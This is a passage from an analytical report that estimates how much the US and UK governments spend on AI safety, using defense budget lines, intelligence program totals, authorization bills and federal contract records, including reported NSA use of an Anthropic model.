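| $54.6B | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Contains the $53.6B | All but about $1B |
| $53.6B | Drone Dominance | Inside the $54.6B | All |
| $20.6B | Defense against drones | Shares $14.4B with the $53.6B | At least $14.4B |

The six figures add up to about $237 billion. Removing the overlaps shown here leaves about $119 billion, which still includes leased logistics sites and anti-drone guns as AI spending. The $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence and the $0.5 billion for Pace Setting Projects may also be part of the $58.5 billion category, so the table gives a minimum for the share that depends on reconciliation.

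### Money that depends on a separate bill

Congress normally funds the military through annual appropriations, known as discretionary spending. For fiscal 2027 the department requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary funds and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. Budget documents call the reconciliation money mandatory. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said the department used reconciliation for increases that were "kind of a one-time plus up" and to gain flexibility over when it commits the funds.

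That flexibility makes the sums hard to compare with a civilian institute's annual budget. The department describes the AI arsenal as a multi-year investment. Spread evenly over five years, the $46 billion would come to $9.2 billion a year.

Reconciliation also makes it harder to trace money after a law passes. The Armed Services Committees, rather than the Appropriations Committees, write the defense part of a reconciliation bill. When Congress gave the military about $150 billion through reconciliation in 2025, it did not publish the usual report linking each provision to a budget line. An analyst can match the 2027 request to its budget lines because the department published an annex. If Congress passed the money as it did in 2025, the law would not include a list like that.

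Spending has been slow as well. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the department had committed only 50 percent of the 2025 money almost a year after the law passed. Even if Congress approved the whole AI arsenal, first-year spending on it could therefore be far below the amount approved.

Congress has shown little sign of approving the $350 billion reconciliation request. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) reported in August that three of the four main defense committees had produced bills close to the $1.1 trillion discretionary request, and that none of those bills addressed the $350 billion. Its list of the biggest losses includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, although the department's annex puts only $53.6 billion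 of the group's money in the reconciliation request. The list also includes $30.5 billion for the Office of the Secretary of Defense but does not mention that nearly all of that sum was for AI computing.

The remaining $1 billion or so requested for the drone group appears to be discretionary. The House bill provides that amount, according to Traders Union's *House Appropriations Committee releases FY27 defense spending bill*.

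Senate appropriators went further in November. Their annual bill, summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, includes nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested through reconciliation. It includes an additional $3 billion for the drone group. If that is on top of the $1 billion in the annual request, the group would receive about $4 billion, 7 percent of what the administration wanted but about 18 times the group's 2026 budget. The committee spread the drone money across the armed services, so the group's own budget line might show less.

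The figures in the Senate summary also imply a rough upper limit on funding for the AI arsenal. Munitions contracts receive $40.6 billion, the Golden Dome missile defense program $9.4 billion, F-35 fighters $5.7 billion and the drone group $3 billion. If all of that comes out of the $69 billion, about $10 billion is left for every other program that the committee moved. The AI arsenal would then receive at most 22 percent of the request, and probably much less, because the committee also increased funding for space programs.

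According to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, the reconciliation bill appeared to have reached a dead end by early December. Republicans had been working on a smaller one with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January after the November elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year on stopgap funding.

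The current stopgap bill, which extends 2026 appropriations, expires on December 11, and the White House budget office has asked for another to run through March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The office also asked for exceptions that would let certain programs grow in the meantime. Akin describes exceptions that include $5 billion for Golden Dome and money for submarines, but doesn't mention any for AI computing.

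Stopgap bills usually bar the Pentagon from starting new programs, and they do not extend reconciliation money. The line named for AI infrastructure had no funding in 2025 or 2026, so a stopgap would have nothing to extend. As of December 2026, the most defensible figure for new spending under that line is zero. The drone group would stay near its 2026 level of $225.9 million unless the department moves money to it from other accounts. The $58.5 billion category shrinks to at most $12.5 billion without reconciliation, and to $9.6 billion if it includes the two smaller AI programs in the special request.

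### Testing and security lines

None of the six lines in the special request is named for AI testing, security or assurance (the military's term for evidence that a system will behave as intended). The published descriptions give no separate amount for such work either. The visible safety share of the $102.5 billion is therefore zero, but the department could be doing safety work inside these programs.

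The most likely place to find safety spending is the $4.5 billion for software and controls in Drone Dominance. The description includes "development and test activities" for the systems a commander uses to instruct a group of machines. Some of this is safety work by the definition used here, because a swarm that misreads its orders is dangerous and finding the fault before deployment reduces the danger. But the main purpose is to make the product work, and the department does not separate the cost of testing from that of writing software. The safety share of this line is somewhere between zero and $4.5 billion, probably nearer zero.

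The $500 million for Pace Setting Projects would pay for using AI to support cyber operations, write intelligence reports, and help with manufacturing and maintenance. It would also help build the department's AI "policies" and "talent", which might include rules for safe deployment and people to enforce them, but the description lists no separate amount for either.

Some AI security work could also fall under the $20.5 billion that MeriTalk reports for cyber capabilities. That money is for defending networks against skilled attackers and moving to "zero trust" security, in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Keeping attackers out of a network makes it harder for them to steal or corrupt the AI models on it. But the money also protects payroll records and email, and no published figure gives the share for AI. If the NSA center has any unclassified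 funding, it could be in this total.

AI testing is also hard to find in the annual request because of how the military pays for testing. A program office usually pays for tests of its own product out of its development budget, while general accounts pay for test ranges and for the officials who check weapons before the services buy them. A search for "test" in the research list will mostly find facilities that serve every kind of weapon, and a search for "AI" will find products. To find an AI testing team, an analyst would have to read the sheets for a $343.7 billion research request one project at a time.

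A testing team could also be too small to notice in the budget request. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per post, 50 full-time testers of military AI would cost $17.5 million. That is more than CAISI's yearly appropriation, but it would be lost in the rounding of a category that the department reports to the nearest $100 million. Spending 1.2 percent of the $6.8 billion for integrating AI into military systems on testing would equal UK AISI's whole budget for 2026–27.

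Descriptions that omit testing are therefore weak evidence that the department does none, but slightly better evidence of its priorities. In the same overview, the department lists "rigorous, realistic testing and evaluation" among Golden Dome's tasks, though it doesn't give a separate amount for that work either. It lists nothing comparable for the AI arsenal.

### The "Classified Programs" lines

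The department's public lists also include lines called "Classified Programs", which give an amount but no description. These lines let the published totals for research and procurement add up without disclosing what the programs are. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* reports that the comptroller's data for fiscal 2027 contain $74.3 billion for unspecified classified programs. That is about 5 percent of the department's $1.45 trillion request.

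Readers of the classified lines may be unable to tell whether the money is for a satellite, a bomber or a team that tests AI models, or which agency will spend it. The Air Force's budget includes "pass-through" funds for other agencies, which in past years have made up about 21 to 22 percent of its total. The magazine estimated that these funds could reach $80 billion or more in 2027, but the public data did not show how much of the $74.3 billion was included. Adding the two figures would risk counting the same money twice. Adding the classified lines to the published total for military intelligence carries the same risk, because secret intelligence programs can appear in both.

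The $74.3 billion is no more useful than the intelligence top lines as an upper bound on AI safety spending, because even one-thousandth of it would be $74 million, close to UK AISI's entire budget.

Secret spending can also exceed this figure, because some classified work is budgeted on lines with ordinary names. For about $15.9 billion of the reconciliation request, the Department of War overview replaces a full description with a comment that details are available at a higher classification. Radar satellites and a military data network in space account for $11.7 billion of this. None of it is on a "Classified Programs" line.

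AI-Enabled Deterrence, at $2.4 billion, is the only program among these with AI in its name. Apart from the note about classification, its public description is that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities." The program could use AI to attack an enemy's networks, or it could defend American AI from attack, which would count as AI security. Its requested funding is about 30 times UK AISI's annual budget, so deciding whether to count it could change an estimate of American safety spending more than every figure published for CAISI. It makes sense to leave the program out of the estimate and record it as unknown.

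An analyst could estimate classified AI spending by assuming that classified programs spend the same share on AI as the annual public request. Without the arsenal, the AI category is $12.5 billion, or about 1.1 percent of $1.1 trillion, which suggests roughly $840 million for AI in the classified lines. If safety's share is 1 to 10 percent, as in the earlier illustration, classified AI safety spending would be between $8 million and $84 million. There is little evidence for either assumption. Secret programs may use AI more heavily than the rest of the military, since it is well suited to sorting intercepted messages and satellite images, or their budgets may go mostly to expensive aircraft and satellites. The range is too wide to show which government spends more.

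## Published totals for secret intelligence spending

Congress gave the two American intelligence programs $109.0 billion for fiscal 2026, of which $78.1 billion went to the National Intelligence Program (NIP) and $30.9 billion to the Military Intelligence Program (MIP). These totals are for intelligence work, unlike the "Classified Programs" lines in the defense request, which could pay for almost anything. The NIP includes money for the NSA. The totals are too large and general to show what any agency spends on AI safety, but an analyst can use them to work out how uncertain an estimate of that spending must be.

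### American totals since 2023

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those through fiscal 2025 come from *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a running table of requests and appropriations kept by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The 2026 appropriations came out at the end of October. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reported the NIP figure, and Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) carried the Pentagon's announcement of the MIP figure.

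| Fiscal year | NIP request | NIP appropriation | MIP request | MIP appropriation | Total request | Total appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 93.7 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 | 101.7 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 101.6 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 115.5 | 109.0 |
| 2027 | 81.9 | – | 50.0 | – | 131.9 | – |

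The requests do not reliably predict what the agencies receive. Congress gave them $5.9 billion more than the administration asked for in 2023 and $6.5 billion less in 2026. The 2026 difference is 650 times CAISSI's appropriation.

The 2027 request, usually rounded to $132 billion, is $16.4 billion larger than the previous one, and all of the growth is in the military program. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) puts the NIP request at $81.9 billion, the same as the year before. The MIP request rose by 49 percent to $50.0 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives only one reason, that the sum is "aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War."

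That announcement doesn't show whether any of the $50.0 billion depends on the stalled reconciliation bill, as most of the department's AI request does. The department is operating under a stopgap that extends 2026 funding, so $109.0 billion is the better figure for current spending. The total for 2027 is due in October 2027.

The $109.0 billion is the amount Congress provided, and neither program publishes what it actually spent. The total also leaves out some intelligence work. ODNI notes that departments may carry out intelligence activities for their own missions that neither program covers. If ordinary defense money pays for the NSA center, the total excludes the center's budget too.

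### How the totals became public

For decades, officials resisted publishing even a total for intelligence spending. In 1994 the House Appropriations Committee published intelligence totals by mistake, and the New York Times reported that the spying budget was $28 billion. The first deliberate disclosure followed a lawsuit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data*. The Director of Central Intelligence released a total of $26.6 billion for fiscal 1997 and $26.7 billion for 1998, then refused to continue.

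Congress required disclosure of the National Intelligence Program (NIP) total in 2007, and the first published figure was $43.5 billion. The Pentagon was not required to disclose the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) total, but it published one for 2010 and later released those for 2007 to 2009. When the government first published an NIP request in February 2011, the MIP request was still secret, and the Federation of American Scientists asked for it. The Pentagon released an MIP request a year later.

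Disclosure has expanded little since then. Congress has occasionally debated publishing a total for each of the 18 agencies and offices in the intelligence community, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* notes that the government publishes only the two program totals each year. In its announcements, ODNI repeats that it will disclose nothing else except appropriations that were never classified.

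The government has also released some of the budget books that agencies send to Congress, with the secret parts blacked out. The Federation of American Scientists lists such books for ODNI, the satellite and mapping agencies and the MIP, but none for the NSA. The newest cover fiscal 2016, long before AI models became a serious security concern. Outsiders have a leaked breakdown of the 2013 budget, but almost nothing more recent that shows how the total is divided among agencies.

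### Britain's total

Britain publishes the outturn, or actual spending, for its Single Intelligence Account, while the United States does not do so for its totals. The British account excludes Defence Intelligence, the armed forces' own intelligence organization, which the Ministry of Defence funds. The account is therefore more comparable to the NIP than to the $109.0 billion for both American programs.

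The account runs to a few billion pounds a year. The government publishes no separate figure for AI or for GCHQ, the agency most likely to work on AI security. The British total, like the American one, therefore does not show what fraction goes to AI or what fraction of AI spending goes to safety.

### What a total allows

Hidden safety spending is the product of three numbers:

**hidden safety spending = total × AI share × safety share**

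The total intelligence budget is public, but the AI share and the safety share are not. The AI share is the fraction of that budget spent on AI of any kind, and the safety share has the same meaning as before.

Suppose that AI takes between 1 and 10 percent of the budget and that safety takes between 0.1 and 5 percent of AI spending. These ranges are illustrative, and no published intelligence budget supports either. For fiscal 2026, they give the following results.

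| AI share | AI spending | Safety share 0.1% | Safety share 1% | Safety share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.09B | $1.1M | $10.9M | $54.5M |
| 5% | $5.45B | $5.5M | $54.5M | $272.5M |
| 10% | $10.9B | $10.9M | $109M | $545M |

The highest result is 500 times the lowest. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per post, the lowest would pay for three people and the highest for more than 1,500. Taking a midpoint would only hide how wide the range is. The average of the two extremes is $273 million and their geometric mean is about $24 million, but no evidence supports either figure.

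A more exact total would not help narrow the estimate of AI safety spending. The government rounds each program's total to the nearest $100 million, so the published sum is within about 0.1 percent of the true figure. The AI share contributes a factor of 10 to the estimate's range and the safety share a factor of 50, so learning the safety share would narrow the range more. A leaked figure for all AI spending would still leave a 50-fold range.

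The published total implies only that safety spending inside the two programs is between zero and $109.0 billion, so $1.1 million and $545 million are not bounds either. The table's results depend on the ranges chosen. With the safety share of 1 to 10 percent used earlier for defense programs, they would run from about $11 million to $1.1 billion. An analyst has no way to show that either range is better.

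One possible check is to apply the AI share of the public defense request, about 1.1 percent outside reconciliation, to intelligence spending. That would put the intelligence agencies' AI budget at about $1.2 billion. If 0.1 to 5 percent of it went to safety, they would spend roughly $1.2 million to $60 million on safety. These figures are too low if intelligence agencies use AI more heavily than the rest of the military, which seems likely.

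The two shares may also move in opposite directions. If an agency buys a lot of access to commercial models and leaves its security team unchanged, its AI share rises and its safety share falls by the same factor, while safety spending stays the same. Large AI budgets usually mean heavy use, and testing costs tend to rise much more slowly than the cost of running models for thousands of analysts. The bottom right corner of the table, which combines a high AI share with a high safety share, is therefore less plausible than either high share alone.

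An analyst can also solve the formula for the share of AI spending that would have to go to safety to match a known civilian budget. If AI accounts for 1 percent of American intelligence spending, matching UK AISI's £60 million (about $80 million) would take 7.3 percent of the AI money. If AI accounts for 10 percent, it would take 0.7 percent. Matching CAISI's $10 million would take 0.9 percent in the first case and 0.09 percent in the second.

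American intelligence agencies together therefore quite likely spend more on AI safety than CAISI receives, since most of the estimates in the table are higher than its funding. It is unclear whether they spend more than UK AISI, and changing either share by a few percentage points could change the answer. Money spread over 18 agencies also may not add up to one capable testing team, and the fraction that goes to the NSA center is unknown.

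By the same calculation, UK AISI probably spends more on AI safety than Britain's secret agencies. The illustrative shares give between £10,000 and £5 million of safety spending for every £1 billion in the Single Intelligence Account. Even at the upper figure, the account would have to be £12 billion to match UK AISI's £60 million, and it is well below that. The agencies could still outspend the institute if GCHQ spent unusually heavily on AI security, but the shares would have to be above the ranges used here.

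CAISSI's $10 million is less than one ten-thousandth of the American total, and no one could tell from the published figures whether an NSA unit of that size had opened or closed. Each program total is rounded to the nearest $100 million, so adding $10 million would leave the published number unchanged about nine times in ten. Otherwise the last digit would change, but no one outside the government would know why. A unit the size of UK AISI would usually change the last digit, but year-to-year changes of several billion dollars would hide it just as well.

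### Changes from year to year

The combined American total rose by $7.9 billion, or 7.8 percent, between 2025 and 2026, after falling by $5.2 billion the year before. The increase alone is not good evidence of growing work on AI, because official interest in AI was intense when the total rose but was hardly declining when it fell.

The published total can fall while AI spending rises steeply. Suppose AI took 2 percent of the intelligence budget in 2024 and 3 percent in 2025. AI spending would have risen 43 percent, from $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion, while the published total fell 5 percent. If the AI share had fallen in 2026, AI spending could have dropped while the total grew.

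AI safety spending is too small to cause changes of this size. Even if it had doubled from the highest figure in the table, it would have added $545 million to the budget, about 7 percent of the 2026 increase. Almost all of the change must have come from other things, plausibly satellites, listening stations, pay or inflation. From 2023 to 2026 the total grew by about 3 percent a year, roughly enough to keep up with prices.

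The yearly figures may not measure the same thing either. Congress sometimes adds supplemental money mid-year, often for a war or another emergency. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) states that the total includes such funding, as the 2024 announcement did, but the 2026 announcement did not mention it, according to ExecutiveGov. If 2026 had no supplement, the ordinary budget grew by more than the published $4.8 billion increase in the NIP. In 2013, automatic cuts reduced the NIP from $52.7 billion to $49.0 billion after Congress had appropriated the money, so anyone comparing that year with the years around it has to choose between the two figures.

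The 49 percent increase in the 2027 military request is just as hard to interpret. Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* reported that the Pentagon released no breakdown. The department might want more AI for analyzing drone footage or more drones, or it might have moved existing programs into the MIP from elsewhere in its budget, which would raise the total without any new spending.

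### AI provisions in the authorization bills

The annual intelligence authorization acts are a better source on what the agencies do about AI, because they set rules and assign tasks, and part of their text is public.

The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law as part of that year's defense authorization, requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI systems the agency buys or builds. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the committees expect this to include continuing tests under real-world conditions, records of where training data came from, and conditions for retraining or retiring a system. Much of this is safety work, but the public text sets no minimum for staff or money, so an agency could meet the requirement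 with a team of specialists or with a few forms.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), goes much further. The committee approved it by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. It has a title on AI with 11 sections, two of which concern the NSA center under its former name, the Artificial Intelligence Security Center.

The first would have the center run a three-year pilot to share intelligence about foreign threats with the companies that develop the most advanced models. Companies could use the information only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity that exploits American AI systems. The center would have to write rules for handling the intelligence and report to the intelligence committees on the pilot's results and on how many took part.

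The second would add to the center's functions under the fiscal 2025 act by requiring it to provide a research test-bed, a set of systems on which outside researchers from companies and universities could study AI security. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) specifies that this includes testing models before deployment, which would make the center's work more like that of UK AISI and CAISI. A test-bed needs computing power and technical staff, so the provision implies new costs if Congress enacts it, but neither the bill's public text nor the report estimates them.

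Other sections would create safety work elsewhere in the intelligence community:

- The community's chief AI officer would set up a process to check whether each agency's tests and benchmarks are adequate for the systems it uses, and another to record security incidents involving AI.
- The Director of National Intelligence would review how AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, identify themselves and gain access to secret information. New policy would have to consider logging what agents do and ways of reversing unauthorized actions.
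- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds high-risk research for the agencies, would study how the agencies' use of AI could escalate a conflict by accident, and what happens when hostile AI systems interact with American ones.
- The NSA's director would assess whether the government's procedure for deciding which software flaws to disclose works for flaws in AI systems.

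All of these count toward safety capacity as defined here, because they would find or reduce dangers from AI. Another section of the title requires an intelligence assessment before the Commerce Department licenses certain exports of AI technology, but it does not count because it is closer to trade policy.

The House committee has approved its own bill for 2027. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would write the NSA center into law, expand it, and significantly increase funding for access to advanced commercial models in intelligence collection and cyber operations, but gives no amounts. The extra money is for using AI, so it would raise the AI share in the formula and probably lower the safety share. An estimate that held the safety share fixed would wrongly count some of this money as an increase in safety spending.

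The classified annexes contain instructions as well as the amounts. In their statement on the 2026 act, the committees say secrecy prevents them from disclosing many of their final decisions on funding and policy direction. An annex could therefore include an order for the NSA center to hire 50 people or stop testing a certain kind of model, and the public sections would look the same.

The Senate bill publicly authorizes $568 million for the Director of National Intelligence's management account and $514 million for the CIA's retirement fund. Together they equal 1.3 percent of the NIP request, and the bill adds further secret amounts to the management account. In its report, the committee judged it impractical to estimate the cost of the legislation because the operations are classified, but it asked the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of the unclassified provisions. If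 published, that estimate could include the first official cost figure for the test-bed or the pilot program, though it would cover only new duties and not the center's existing budget.

Another section of the Senate bill would require the government to use secure systems for the NIP's budget work, including committing and spending the money. The 2026 statement had asked only for a study of the idea. Some traces of intelligence spending now appear in unclassified financial systems. If the bill became law, outsiders could lose access to some of them, making spending harder to estimate.

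## Contract and procurement records

Contract records are among the few sources that let outsiders examine defense and intelligence spending one purchase at a time. A record can show the supplier, the buying office, the date and the amount, details that a budget total leaves out. The records cover civilian agencies and much of the ordinary military well, but they omit purchases whose details are secret. Public purchases are also hard to count, and two counts of federal AI contracts over roughly the same three years differ by a factor of three.

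### What agencies must report

American agencies enter their contracts in a public database, the Federal Procurement Data System. *Subpart 4.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires them to report every unclassified purchase above a small-purchase threshold, including orders under existing contracts and later changes to the recorded details. They normally have three business days after an award to complete the entry. The public cannot see defense contracts until 90 days after signing, a delay intended to reduce the risk to military operations.

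Section 4.606(c) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lists the contracts that agencies do not report to the federal procurement database. Its sixth item excludes contracts for which "the required data would constitute classified information." The fifth item is broader and excludes purchases that another legal authority keeps out of the database, for example because reporting them would compromise national security. Agencies do not have to enter a placeholder for what they omit, so an analyst who finds no NSA contract with an AI company cannot tell whether none exists or the agency withheld it. The "Classified Programs" lines in the defense budget at least give an amount.

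The sixth item depends on whether the reported details are classified, so a company that does classified work can still appear if its name, the price and a short description are unclassified. When naming the company could endanger the mission, the contracting officer may enter a generic code instead of the company's identifier.

The database also omits subcontracts, which matters for AI because an agency can use a model through another company's platform. Spy agencies mostly run their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026. Even an unclassified record of a payment to a cloud provider might not show how much went to the model's developer.

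The regulation's definition of a contract action also excludes grants and "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules that the military often uses for prototypes. Some other transactions still reach the database. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found 185 AI-related agreements of this kind signed between 2013 and 2024. Their median value was almost $1 million, compared with $150,000 for contracts, so missing a few would matter more than missing the same number of contracts.

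Contract records also omit free access to a model, because the regulation covers only purchases, rentals and leases made with public money. CAISSI's voluntary testing agreements with developers would not appear if they involved no payment, though they are probably worth more to the center than many of its purchases.

Britain publishes contract notices on Find a Tender and Contracts Finder, but its procurement law lets public bodies withhold contracts on national security grounds. As with the NSA, the absence of a published GCHQ contract is therefore weak evidence that no contract exists.

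### Ceilings, commitments and payments

A contract can have three values. The ceiling is the most the government could pay if it used every option and placed every order the contract allows. The obligation is the sum it has legally committed so far, and the outlay is the sum it has paid. Because the procurement database does not report accounting data, studies that use it can give ceilings and obligations but not outlays.

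*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, shows how far these values can differ. It is part of a series of three editions, each covering contracts awarded since the previous one.

| Edition | Contracts awarded | Number | Committed | Ceiling | Committed share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Oct 2016–Jan 2022 | 472 | $261M | $355M | 74% |
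| 2024 | Jan 2022–Sept 2023 | 489 | $675M | $4.6B | 15% |
| 2026 | Sept 2023–March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2B | $91.8B | 8% |

In the latest edition, the ceiling on federal AI contracts was $91.8 billion, of which the government had committed only 8 percent. It may never spend most of the rest, because the largest part of the ceiling belongs to contracts under which agencies agree on a price for each order as they place it. If federal AI contracts are reported to be worth $92 billion, that figure is the most agencies could spend.

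The choice of value also changes the growth rate. Between the first two editions, the Defense Department's AI contract commitments nearly tripled from $190 million to $557 million, as TIME reported, while its contract ceilings grew sixteenfold from $269 million to $4.3 billion.

Spending is even harder to estimate from announcements of deals with AI companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon said it had reached agreements with several of the largest technology companies to put more AI on classified networks. Such a deal can set who may supply the military and on what terms, but leave the amounts to later orders. Adding a deal's announced value to the value of the orders placed under it would count the same money twice.

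### How studies count AI contracts

Denford and colleagues searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in a commercial collection of federal contracts. The method is easy to understand and repeat, but it misses AI work described in other terms and counts the whole value of a contract that mentions AI only in passing. The search also leaves out grants and classified contracts.

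The series covers periods of different lengths, which exaggerates its growth. Commitments rose almost elevenfold between the second and third editions, but the third covers 30 months and the second 20, so the monthly increase was about sevenfold. TIME described the second edition as comparing the periods ending in August 2022 and August 2023. If the later period was only 12 months long, the monthly increase was about fourfold.

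Some of the details in the latest edition also conflict. It attributes 98 percent of AI spending to two industry codes, but the commitments it gives for them add up to $383 million, or 5 percent of the $7.2 billion total. Those sums probably come from the previous edition. It also lists 657 Defense Department contracts in 2024, when the whole dataset had 489. The larger number may include the department's 254 contracts from the first edition.

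The series' assessment of the government's AI maturity has also changed. In *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) saw a shift to multiyear contracts as a likely sign that agencies were moving from pilots to full use. Two years later, Denford and colleagues concluded that the government was still experimenting, partly because 87 percent of suppliers had only one or two contracts.

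Stanford HAI tracks timing more carefully and covers more kinds of award. It counts commitments only from the point when AI-related work first appears in an award, so if a $50 million computing contract adds an AI task in its fourth year, the money committed earlier is left out. Stanford HAI estimates that the United States invested about $20.5 billion in AI between 2013 and 2024, made up of $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in other transactions.

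Including grants greatly reduces the military's share of federal AI funding. Denford and colleagues put the Defense Department's share of federal AI contracting at 98.9 percent, measured by contract ceilings. Stanford HAI puts it at 74 percent of the $810 million that agencies committed through contracts and other transactions in 2024. But agencies also awarded about $5 billion in AI grants that year, of which the department provided only 2 percent. Including those grants lowers its share to about 12 percent. All three shares are defensible, but only the first two are limited to purchases.

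Neither study separates contracts for testing or securing AI from contracts for using it. Denford and colleagues sort contracts by agency, supplier and industry, and Stanford HAI sorts American awards by agency and state. A contract to test a model for dangerous abilities could have the same industry code as a contract to build a chatbot. The share of these totals that goes to safety is as uncertain as it is in the defense budget.

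Stanford HAI's British and American figures are not directly comparable, because the British sources often give the ceiling of a multiyear buying arrangement, while the American figure counts commitments. Stanford HAI found 738 AI-related contracts in Britain between 2013 and 2024, worth $1.6 billion, of which $454 million was in 2024. Taken at face value, the 2024 figure is more than half of what the United States spent on AI contracts and other transactions that year. The error could be large: if British buyers committed only 15 percent of the $454 million, as American agencies had in the 2024 Brookings edition, the total would be $68 million. That is an extreme case, since many British awards are ordinary contracts.

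Two counts that use the same American database can also disagree. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, by Deltek, a company that sells market research to government contractors, found $5.6 billion in AI contract commitments over those three fiscal years. Stanford HAI's yearly series implies about $1.9 billion for contracts from 2022 to 2024. The difference most likely comes from what each counts as AI. Deltek also warned against relying heavily on its data until the effects of agency reorganizations and canceled contracts had settled.

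Some researchers avoid plain keyword searches because official records describe purchases inconsistently. *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, used contracts that the data company Govini had already sorted. This approach can find AI work that keywords miss, but outsiders have to trust Govini's sorting.

### The NSA and Anthropic

None of these methods would reveal the NSA's arrangement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and has tried since February 2026 to block it as a supplier. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it was using Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos Preview, according to an April Axios report summarized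 in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, according to officials, Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified agreement to keep the NSA's access to the company's products. The agreement would omit the "any lawful use" language and bar the use of the model on Americans' data. In the meantime, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had authorized the agency to keep using the model. OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA, so an analyst who found it in the records would have been wrong to assume that it gave the NSA access.

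In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to adapt its Mythos model, and that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations. The delivery was exempt from the Pentagon's ban, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

These reports establish with reasonable confidence that the NSA uses the model, and they give some of the planned terms. They rely largely on unnamed officials, and the NSA has declined to comment. None gives a price or confirms that the parties signed the contract. Six engineers would cost about $2.1 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a post. However, Anthropic's engineers probably cost more than federal staff, and the computing could cost far more than the engineers.

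If the contract's details are classified, the reporting exemption covers it. Open records could then be misleading, because they would show the Pentagon cutting off Anthropic but not one of its largest agencies negotiating to keep the company's model. Outsiders know about the arrangement partly because the dispute attracted reporters. A supplier that received less press coverage could have a similar contract without outsiders noticing.

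Even the contract's price would not show how much the NSA spends on safety, because it would not separate AI use from safety work. Breaking into foreign networks with a model is AI use. Using the model to find weaknesses in American classified systems is both, because it protects those systems and also measures what the model could do in an attacker's hands. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) confirmed that a test of this kind took place, after a senator mentioned it at a hearing.

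The spending missing from the records could be as large as the spending in them. The administration was moving $800 million of existing money to get computing capacity for the intelligence agencies more quickly, in addition to a secret $9 billion request for chips. The $800 million alone is almost as much as the total value of the AI contracts and other transactions Stanford HAI counted for 2024.

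Britain's secret agencies may have obtained the same model without a contract of their own, since Axios reported that they have access through UK AISI. If so, a search for a GCHQ purchase would find nothing even if Britain published every contract. Some of the civilian institute's work would also serve the secret agencies.

### Searching after the change of name

Keyword counts have been less reliable since the executive order of September 29, 2026, which renamed AI "super intelligence" and introduced the abbreviation "SI". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a law firm's analysis, predicts that the new terms will spread to solicitations and other procurement documents. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* notes, as a warning to companies, that a document without the words "artificial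 intelligence" may use the new terms instead.

The change will affect the two main series at different speeds. Denford and colleagues count new contracts by their descriptions, so a contract described only as "SI" would drop out at once. Their latest period averaged 58 new contracts a month, so if half of them switched terms, the old search would miss about 29 a month. Stanford HAI keeps counting money on an award after AI has appeared in it. Its total would fall more slowly, because agencies need not reword older contracts, which would keep receiving money under the old name.

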